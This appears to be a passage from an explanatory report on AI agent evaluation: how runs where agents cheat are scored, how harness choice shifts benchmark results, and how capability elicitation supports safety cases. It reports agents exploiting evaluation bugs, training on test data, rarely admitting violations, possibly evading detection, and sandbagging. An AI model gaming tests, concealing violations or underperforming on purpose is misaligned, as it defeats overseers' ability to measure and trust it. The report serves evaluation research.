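Replacing the scores of flagged runs with base-model scores can have a large effect on a single benchmark. Opus 4.6 had 12 runs and eight flags on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. If each flag marks a different run, eight of the 12 scores in its 24.7% average are base-model scores, and the other four runs must have averaged around 50%. Those four aren't a representative sample either, because three of them started from SmolLM3-3B, the only base model with which Opus never broke the contamination rule. Neither 24.7% nor 50% is therefore a good estimate of how well Opus can train a model to write code.

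Giving a run the base-model score for a violation isn't always a penalty. Running in the open-source harness OpenCode, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 5.8% on HumanEval, less than the 12.8% that the untrained models scored. An honest agent that damages its model can therefore score lower than one the judge catches cheating. Scoring violations as zero would fix this, but it would make the average even less informative about training skill.

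*To Train or To Game*, a commentary on the benchmark, objects that the reset is only an after-the-fact correction. The agents' instructions list the forbidden actions but don't mention the penalty, so the penalty is unlikely to deter them. Announcing it might reduce violations but could also give agents a reason to hide them.

CoEvoBench, where a builder can change both a model and its harness, uses a narrower correction. If Xiao and colleagues confirm that a builder cheated, they put the original model weights back and test them with the harness the builder submitted:

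$$\text{reported score} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Test}(\theta_0, H^*) & \text{if they confirm cheating} \\ \mathrm{Test}(\theta^*, H^*) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the original set of weights, *θ*\* is the trained set and *H*\* is the submitted harness. The correction keeps the builder's work on the harness and removes only what training added. A builder that gained little from training therefore loses little when the evaluators catch it cheating. The correction also works only if the forbidden information went into the weights. If a builder read protected files and wrote what it learned into the harness, the corrected score would still include that advantage.

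In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues report each run's score, mark the run as clean or cheating, and average all three runs of each pairing. Including a flagged run in the average makes sense if the exploit failed, because it did not raise the score. If the exploit succeeded, even one such run could raise the three-run average by many points.

| Rule for a run with a violation | Used by | Main weakness |
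|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | METR, as its standard method | Understates ability if the agent could have done the task honestly |
| Give it the untrained model's score | PostTrainBench | Discards honest work, and can beat an honest run that went badly |
| Restore the original weights and keep the harness | CoEvoBench | Misses forbidden information in the harness |
| Keep the score and mark the run | Meta-Agent Challenge | Inflates the average if the exploit worked |

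### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can keep running. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

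| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The way testers count cheating therefore determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks like an ordinary frontier model or one far ahead of its rivals.

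Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated can inflate its success rate. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if the six runs count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. Discarding them leaves two successes in four runs, or 50%. That would be a fair estimate if the agent had cheated at random. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs mostly removes tasks it would otherwise have failed, and 50% is too high.

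Discarding also removes evidence where a time horizon needs it most. Evaluators estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A simple curve of this kind is:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 95% of one-hour tasks and 85% of four-hour tasks, and the evaluators have no usable results on longer ones. The curve through those two points puts the horizon at 29 hours. If the model solved 90% of the four-hour tasks, the horizon would be 236 hours. Results on 30-hour tasks would show which estimate was closer.

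Similarly, after METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of its interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The other two treatments are easier to interpret as limits on what the model would have achieved without cheating. Counting every cheating run as a failure gives the result if the model could have solved none of those tasks without cheating, and counting every one as a success gives the result if it could have solved them all. Apart from chance and detection errors, its performance without cheating lies between these limits. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they are so far apart that METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

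METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This reassurance about risk rested mostly on evidence from outside the test, namely the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

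A better remedy is to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again, which replaces the missing results with real ones. The model may find new loopholes, though, and each round takes time and money.

### Which violations count, and who finds them

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, covers both scoring and detection. It advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce, and only those rules. Otherwise, a difference between two models may come from how they interpret a vague rule.

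CAISI found faults in its own instructions. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with known vulnerabilities, it had told agents not to look up any additional information, but it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable, as human researchers often do this. The new rule allows the download but forbids looking up exploit code or detailed analyses. CAISI also now requires agents to use the vulnerability in the task description, so an agent that crashes the target with a generic attack fails, even though it causes the required outcome. On another cybersecurity benchmark, Cybench, CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't search for published solutions. An agent that did so broke no stated rule, though its score may be uninformative.

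CAISI suggests that evaluators may discard violations when they are rare and automatically mark them as failures when they are common. This is sensible for a simple success rate. If 1% of runs involve cheating, counting them all as failures instead of successes changes the score by only one percentage point. But a few violations can greatly distort a time horizon if they are all on the longest tasks, so evaluators should check how common cheating is at each task length before discarding any.

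To find violations, CAISI uses AI models to review transcripts, because people can't read them all and spot checks may miss rare behaviour. The first AI reviewers flagged too much, such as every internet search, and people checked the flags and refined the criteria. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models and uses their disagreements to find unclear rules. It also gives the models examples of what to flag and what to ignore, along with each task's intended solution. Without that solution, the models often flagged legitimate work on cybersecurity puzzles as a shortcut.

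If cheating is rare, even an accurate reviewer can flag more clean runs than violations. Suppose agents cheat in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a reviewer catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the clean runs. It will flag 18 violations and 49 clean runs, so nearly three quarters of its flags will be wrong. An automatic penalty would then punish mostly honest runs. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by having people confirm every violation their auditing agent flags, though this doesn't catch the violations the agent misses.

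An auditor can also miss a violation that its instructions don't cover. The PostTrainBench judge reads the agent's code and decides whether the agent trained on test data or used a forbidden model. Its instructions don't mention the API key, so an agent that misused the key could keep its score. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may miss violations or flag legitimate runs. Missed violations matter most for the best results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for the official version. The judge must have cleared that run, since a flagged run gets the base-model score, but the same agent had repeatedly trained on BFCL's test data. Anyone citing that run as a case of an agent beating human engineers should first check it by hand.

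### Separate scores for capability and conduct

Evaluators don't have to put capability and conduct into one number. In the wholesaler's order database, suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks and the instructions forbid it to open a table of corrected orders. It solves 20 tasks within the rules, fails 12, and copies the answers to the other eight from the table. The evaluators then remove the table and rerun all 40 tasks. A report could contain the following:

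| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Capability: tasks solved within the rules | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Capability: upper limit, if it could have solved all eight copied tasks honestly | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Capability: tasks solved after the evaluators removed the table | 23 of 40 (58%) |
| Conduct: runs in which it opened the forbidden table | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Conduct: runs in which it admitted this in its final message | 2 of those 8 |

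The wholesaler can see that the agent can do a little over half the work and that it shouldn't have access to anything it must not read. A single score of 50% would leave out the second point, and a score of 70% would count it in the agent's favor.

The conduct figures depend partly on the test, because an agent can only break a rule when it has the opportunity. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the task also affect how often a model cheats. A violation rate of 20% therefore describes this agent when it has these instructions and is able to access this table. To compare two agents' conduct, evaluators would need to give both the same rules and the same opportunities to break them.

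Neither set of figures measures how good the agent is at finding exploits. To measure that, evaluators could set tasks in which breaking in is the goal, and record how long skilled people take on the same tasks. A low score might only mean that the model refused, as models nearly always did when Lu and colleagues told them to attack the evaluation.

A falling violation rate is also ambiguous, because the model may be breaking fewer rules or hiding its violations better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Evaluators could test their auditors by planting known violations in the transcripts, including carefully disguised ones. They could then publish the conduct score with the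 share of planted violations that the auditors caught.

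## Should models be compared in one common harness or each in its best?

A harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and the rest of the harness can affect how many tasks it solves. Anyone comparing two models must therefore choose between running both in a common harness and running each in the one that suits it best. In September 2026, this choice changed one model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

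### The case for one harness

If evaluators give two models the same prompts, tools and memory, nobody can say that they helped one more than the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, takes this approach with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. According to the news site The Decoder, the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than the human intelligence built into the system around it. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, but the strategies people had put into the harness did not carry over to an unfamiliar game, where it scored 0%.

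A common harness also makes scores from different benchmarks easier to compare, because each benchmark usually comes with its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on seven benchmarks in one general-purpose harness and kept each benchmark's criteria for success. On a database benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.6 points higher than its published result, apparently because the original harness had often failed to parse the model's actions.

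But a common harness can suit some models better than others. On τ-bench Retail, a set of customer-service tasks, the published scores were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the common harness, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. Based on the records of the runs, Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's wordier outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. Other differences from the original tests may also have contributed. A buyer who saw only the common-harness scores would choose the older model, possibly because of a formatting problem that an engineer could fix.

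### The case for a harness that suits each model

Developers train their models to work with particular tools and a particular kind of memory, so a harness without them may hide ability that customers would see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasons privately before each action, but ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

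OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result and ran the test itself, but neither setting gives the model any information about the games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings that are open to all of a provider's customers. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if testers report the settings and the cost.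 The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model, without features that Claude's interface already offered, in which case the harness was not fully common to both models.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which of its visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. The scores and costs below come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize and cover games that ARC Prize does not publish.

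| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in $ thousands, Standard | Cost in $ thousands, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

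The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is more than 35 points at every setting. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so smaller differences, such as those between effort settings in the Provider Adapter harness, may be due to chance.

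The same model played the same games in both tests, so the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% isn't progress over time. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. The improvement from Sol to Astra is still very large.

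Models are harder to compare fairly in the richer harness. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the public games, while ARC Prize's 99.9% for Astra comes from the unpublished ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the common harness, but The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Someone who ranks Astra's 99.9% above Opus 5's 30.2% is therefore comparing harnesses as well as models. The Provider Adapter scores are also so close to 100% that a better model could hardly score higher.

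### What controlled comparisons found

The Astra results cover one model and one kind of task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the planner–actor–rater harness, it plays three roles, one of which checks the work of another. In the planner-then-executor harness, it writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each model was to attempt each question three times in each harness, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

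The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst harness on the 86 harder questions. A software fault ended many of the Anthropic models' runs, mostly in the two planning harnesses, so Starace calculated the gap twice, once counting the affected runs as wrong and once excluding them.

| Model | Gap with affected runs counted as wrong | Gap with affected runs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
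| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The largest gap is 28 points, between Opus's 56% in ReAct and its 84% in planner–actor–rater. The gap may be too large, since the excluded runs could have been on harder questions. Starace also warns that the ReAct harness had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model depended most on the harness, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend on it less.

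The harness may also have changed which model ranked higher, although Starace doesn't make this claim. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% in planner-then-executor. In ReAct, GPT-5.5 led by about 76% to 69%, based on the reported gaps. With only 86 questions, either lead could be due to chance.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller effects in software repair. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran models in an unchanged harness to measure run-to-run variation. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as a typical rerun, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

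The exceptions favored different harnesses. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

Such exceptions can change the ranking of models with similar scores. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks two models solved in each of two runs.

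| Harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | HY4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24, 23 | 23, 24 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 21, 20 | 26, 24 |
| OpenCode | 27, 27 | 21, 24 |

HY4-Preview beats DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent, loses to it in OpenCode, and ties with it in Claude Code, but 45 tasks are too few to be sure that this reversal is real. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 tasks in every harness, far more than any of the other six models, so it ranked first regardless of harness.

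The two studies conflict less than their largest numbers suggest. Liu and Han compared finished products, whereas Starace compared a basic ReAct agent with two designs written for the study. A poor harness can greatly reduce a model's performance, while swapping one good harness for another may matter little. The harness matters especially when a model is short of memory. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 text tokens of context and compared two versions of a harness. One kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and responded when the model got stuck or repeated itself. The second version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The two harnesses in the Astra tests also differed in memory.

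A model's best harness is not necessarily its developer's own. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested two models on 80 private coding tasks, each in its developer's harness and in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. The true differences could be several points in either direction. When Arjmandi split the tasks by type after seeing the results, Anthropic's harness trailed the neutral one by 9 points on repository work and led by 24 on programming-contest problems. If that pattern holds, the best harness for a model also depends on the task.

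### How much tuning is equal?

Evaluators who want each model in its best harness therefore have to try several and improve them, and they rarely do this equally for every model. Starace points out that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its paper on time horizons and did less for the others. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. Lower bounds can support a claim about one model, but they weaken comparisons, because a lightly tuned model's score may be further below its real ability than a heavily tuned model's.

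Even the work of connecting a harness to a benchmark can change the score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

Evaluators could equalize tuning in at least three ways. They could put the same amount of engineering time into each model's harness (equal effort), spend the same amount of money on each model while tuning (equal budget), or tune each harness until further work adds very little, however long that takes (equal result).

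These rules can rank the same two models differently. Suppose a day of tuning costs $2,000 in model calls for model C and $500 for model D, and their scores improve as follows.

| Days of tuning | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 53% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% |
| 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 16 | 61% | 55% |

With equal effort, meaning four days of tuning each, both models score 54%. With an equal budget of $4,000 each, C gets two days and scores 49%, while D gets eight days and scores 55%. If "equal result" means that engineers stop tuning each model once doubling the tuning time has added no more than one point, they stop after 16 days with C, which scores 61%, and after four days with D, which scores 54%.

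Equal result suits a claim about dangerous capabilities, since a determined attacker might keep tuning. It costs the most ($32,000 for C in this example, compared with $2,000 for D), and engineers may stop just before someone has a better idea. Equal budget suits a company with a fixed sum to spend on getting an agent to work. Equal effort is the easiest to check, but it favours models whose quirks the engineers already know. Under any of these rules, engineers should tune only on development tasks and fix the stopping rule before they start.

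The cost of running the finished agent needs a separate limit, which can also favour one harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness with 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in another with 256.9 million. A tight token limit would barely affect the first harness but might stop the second long before it finished.

### Reporting several levels of support

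Evaluators can report results from more than one harness. ARC Prize's testing policy now provides for separate, clearly labelled results from the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. Other benchmarks could do the same and add a third harness that engineers have tuned on development tasks under a stated rule. If one model leads in all three, evaluators can say which model is ahead without agreeing on which harness is fairest. If the order changes, readers can use the results from the harness closest to their intended use, and can see how much of a model's score depends on engineering that someone would have to pay for.

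The main drawback is cost. At the prices in the Astra table, the six Standard runs cost about $240,000 and the six Provider Adapter runs another $118,000, for one model with no reruns. Liu and Han recommend at least one rerun alongside every reported difference between harnesses, which would add to the cost. A tuned level also takes engineers' time, and they would have to repeat much of the work for each new model.

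Reporting several scores also makes it easier for companies to advertise the most flattering one, or to compare it with a rival's score from a different level. Benchmark organisers could refuse to rank scores across levels, but they can't stop others from ranking them that way.

Evaluators could run fewer tests by testing every model in the common harness and using the other levels only for comparisons that they might change. In Liu and Han's results, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview would need extra tests, but none would be needed to establish that Claude Opus 5.5 came first. This could miss a model that does badly only because the common harness doesn't suit it, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done on ARC-AGI-3. Trying every low-scoring model in one other harness on a small sample of tasks would catch the worst of these cases.

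## When does a frozen score show what an agent could do in deployment?

An agent can have a suitable harness in a test and still work under conditions that nobody will meet in deployment. How much this matters depends on what evaluators claim the score shows. An ordinary user types a request into a public product, supplies no documents and gives up after a few tries. A company supplies manuals, logins and staff who answer questions. A determined attacker may have stolen documents, can keep trying as long as failure has no consequences, and can retrain the model if its weights are public. No single choice of what information to give the agent and what to withhold suits all three cases, so evaluators should write down their claim before they choose.

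### Matching the held-out tasks to the claim

The claim also determines which tasks to hold out. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the ones its developers worked on. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues checked 33 agent benchmarks against this rule, and gave designers credit even if they had only planned a suitable held-out set.

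| What the agent is supposed to handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that do so |
|---|---|---|
| One task in stable conditions, such as US school maths problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task in changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that may change its layout | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
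| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Seventeen of the benchmarks had no held-out set at all and no stated plan to add one.

The agent STeP led the leaderboard of WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of popular websites, with 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, the agent added a set ending to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. The developers had set out to solve tasks they knew in advance, so this wasn't cheating. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that the score would mislead a company choosing a web agent for its own sites.

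By this rule, the benchmarks in which agents build other agents support fairly narrow claims. AgentSWE and CoEvoBench test whether a builder can prepare an agent for work the builder knows is coming. A method that helps in EvoAgentBench might not help with tasks that need entirely new procedures. If deployment brings new kinds of work, scores like these will tend to be too high.

Holding out too much causes the opposite error. If the wholesaler only wants an agent to correct orders, testing it on payroll records would understate its usefulness.

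The way a test presents its tasks can also distort costs. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, asks all the questions about a book at once, so a model given the whole book processes it only once. Real readers ask one question at a time. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving a model the whole book with retrieving only the relevant passages, and found the two about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much when the questions were asked together, but less than a twentieth as much when they were asked separately.

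### What a frozen test leaves out

People often help a deployed agent as it works, but most tests don't allow this. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A test without human feedback would have suggested that the model couldn't solve these problems. But the higher score partly reflects the people giving feedback, so it supports a claim about the model and a helper working together.

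Deployed agents may also keep memories from one task to the next, receive new documentation, or improve after release. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget, without outside help or a stronger model. The agent was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an openly available model, in an existing harness for security puzzles from a high-school competition. The researchers removed 10 unsolvable puzzles, used 54 for development and kept 36 for the test.

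They tried five ways of improving the agent:

- starting again after a failed attempt
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- training the model on 33 of its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the harness's workflow

The starting agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. With a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which cost less than $36, the best method raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a rate of at least 81%.

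Much of that gain comes from having more than one attempt. If every puzzle had the same 58% chance of success on each try, two tries would reach 82%. The extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, because real agents gain less than this from retrying, and rewriting the instructions after each failure worked better than just trying again.

The gain also depends on whether failure has lasting consequences. An attacker who has a copy of a program can start over as often as he likes. Wei and colleagues assume that he gets only one attempt on a live system that locks an account after several wrong passwords, so he has to improve the agent beforehand. Training the agent and redesigning its workflow can both help, but they use more computation, and on a small compute budget most of the risk comes from repeated attempts.

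The most effective method changes the agent's instructions between attempts at the same test task, which a frozen test would not allow. To find out what an attacker could achieve, evaluators could instead freeze the whole improvement procedure, including its budget, and run it on each test task. Wei and colleagues recommend at least raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has.

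Later work with stronger models also suggests that a single attempt on a small budget understates hacking ability. The evidence comes from UK AISI's experiments with larger token caps and from *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark where agents attack realistic web applications and company networks built for the test. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 16.1% of the web tasks in an average attempt, but on 28.2% in at least one of three attempts. On the network tasks, the figures were 31.7% and 43.9%. Neither study compares improvement methods on a fixed budget, so it isn't clear whether $36 would still buy as large a gain.

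### When added tools make an agent worse

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) found that additions to a harness after release can hurt an agent's performance as well as help it, so a frozen score is not necessarily a lower bound on performance in deployment. The benchmark adds tools, written procedures (called skills) or specialist agents to a harness in stages, starting with the most widely used. The agent first attempts each task at the earliest stage where everything the task needs is available, then again at later stages. The task and the model stay the same, and the agent carries no memories forward, so a lower score at a later stage must come from the larger harness or from chance.

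In relative terms, performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% when the harness gained tools, 13.8% when it gained skills and 46.4% when it gained specialist agents. The last figure is uncertain because the project's web page, Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, lists 34.7% as the largest loss. Adding specialist agents may do the most harm because a lead agent without tools of its own has to choose among them and coordinate their work.

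Yet extra tools helped on average in a different comparison. GPT-5 solved 26.0% of 454 office tasks when it had only the tools each task needed, and 30.2% when it had the whole catalogue. With the whole catalogue, it also used nearly three times as many text tokens. An agent may do best with more tools than it needs but fewer than a company eventually accumulates.

Memory had mixed effects too. The best memory method raised the score on the office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%. On a second set of 63 tasks, the agent scored 10.1% with the same method and 12.2% without memory. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that memory helped. Two automatic methods, one that rewrites the agent's prompt and one that rewrites its harness, also improved the office score but not the score on the second set.

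These results come mainly from GPT-5, which is more than a year old, and newer models may do better in a crowded harness. GPT-5 used almost none of the skills available to it, while GPT-5.5 used 82% of them when the harness offered only relevant ones. A company can't tell from either result how its own agent will respond to new tools, but it could keep a sample of the original test tasks and rerun them after each significant change.

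### Testing the same tasks with different information

Instead of choosing one information split, evaluators can run the same tasks under several. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, did this with 1,507 real software vulnerabilities. An agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. It always gets the source code, and each level adds information:

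| Level | Information added |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A written description of the vulnerability |
| 2 | A record of where the program crashes |
| 3 | The repair and the repaired source code |

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and did much better still at levels 2 and 3. These results are from 2025 and don't show what current models can do.

AgentCyberRange borrows this design and has more recent results. In its web tasks, agents at the lowest level get only the application's address. The next level adds which pages are vulnerable, and the highest adds the type of each vulnerability. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks. Liu, Dai and colleagues also found that telling agents which pages to look at raised their success by up to 21.8 points. The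 agents' main difficulty was therefore often finding a weakness. A defender who saw only the lowest-level score could underestimate what the same agent would do with a leaked security report.

Which CyberGym level is the most realistic depends on the claim the score is meant to support. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* calls level 1 the most realistic, because a developer who receives a bug report has the code and a description, and says that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. But Wang, Shi and colleagues designed level 3 to represent an attacker who studies a published repair before everyone has installed it. That attacker has the repair, so giving it to the agent leaks nothing.

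A low score at level 0 is particularly easy to misread as a low ability to find vulnerabilities, because the agent may look for any vulnerability but gets credit only for the one the evaluators chose. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% at this level, but when Wang, Shi and colleagues ran it without a target on the latest versions of 431 software projects, they confirmed seven previously unknown vulnerabilities.

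Evaluators also have to decide how much feedback to allow during the test. In the protocol of *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), a level 1 agent can try as many inputs as it likes on the vulnerable program and learn whether each one causes a crash. It never sees the repaired version, and only the input it declares final counts. The agent is therefore close to the position of someone with a copy of the vulnerable software, and it can't use the hidden part of the scoring to search for an answer.

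### From "we could not elicit it" to "it cannot do it"

A developer who wants to use a low score as evidence that a model can't do something must show that the evaluators tried hard enough. The developer might do this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the elicitation part of such arguments. The table combines the main assumptions and objections from both.

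| Step | What the developer has to assume | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threats | The list includes the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Some attack methods are secret, and others are new |
| Choose the test tasks | A model that fails these tasks would also fail in a real attack | The developer picks tasks the model is bad at, or a total score hides one strong skill |
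| Set a danger threshold | A lower score means the model gives attackers little help | Study participants have different motives and constraints from real attackers |
| Elicit the ability | The evaluators do at least as well as the attacker would | The attacker has better training data or an unpublished technique |
| Rule out sandbagging | Training would remove any deliberate underperformance | The model hides an ability only on tasks outside the training set |
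| Apply the result to deployment | Conditions stay as they were in the test | Harnesses and training methods improve after release |

How much elicitation effort a test needs depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think that limited elicitation may be enough for unskilled attackers, but that sophisticated attackers call for the best available methods. The comparison between testers and attackers is sometimes fairly simple, as in a Redwood Research example where 100 full-time contractors try to get a model to do something dangerous. The team is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it represents, so its failure is good evidence that they would fail too. No team could represent the whole machine-learning research community in this way.

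Developers can partly deal with later improvements by repeating the tests as methods advance. This works only while the model stays on their servers, because once the weights are public they can't restrict or withdraw it in response to a worrying result. A claim that an open model can't do something therefore has to allow for improvements that nobody has made yet.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for fine-tuning and five for testing. If the model deliberately underperforms on just one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half. Fine-tuning on the other half might then not change the behaviour, and the evaluators would record a failure that looks genuine. More tasks of each kind would reduce the risk, but Redwood Research notes that a model might hide the abilities that matter most strategically,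 and there may be few tasks that test them.

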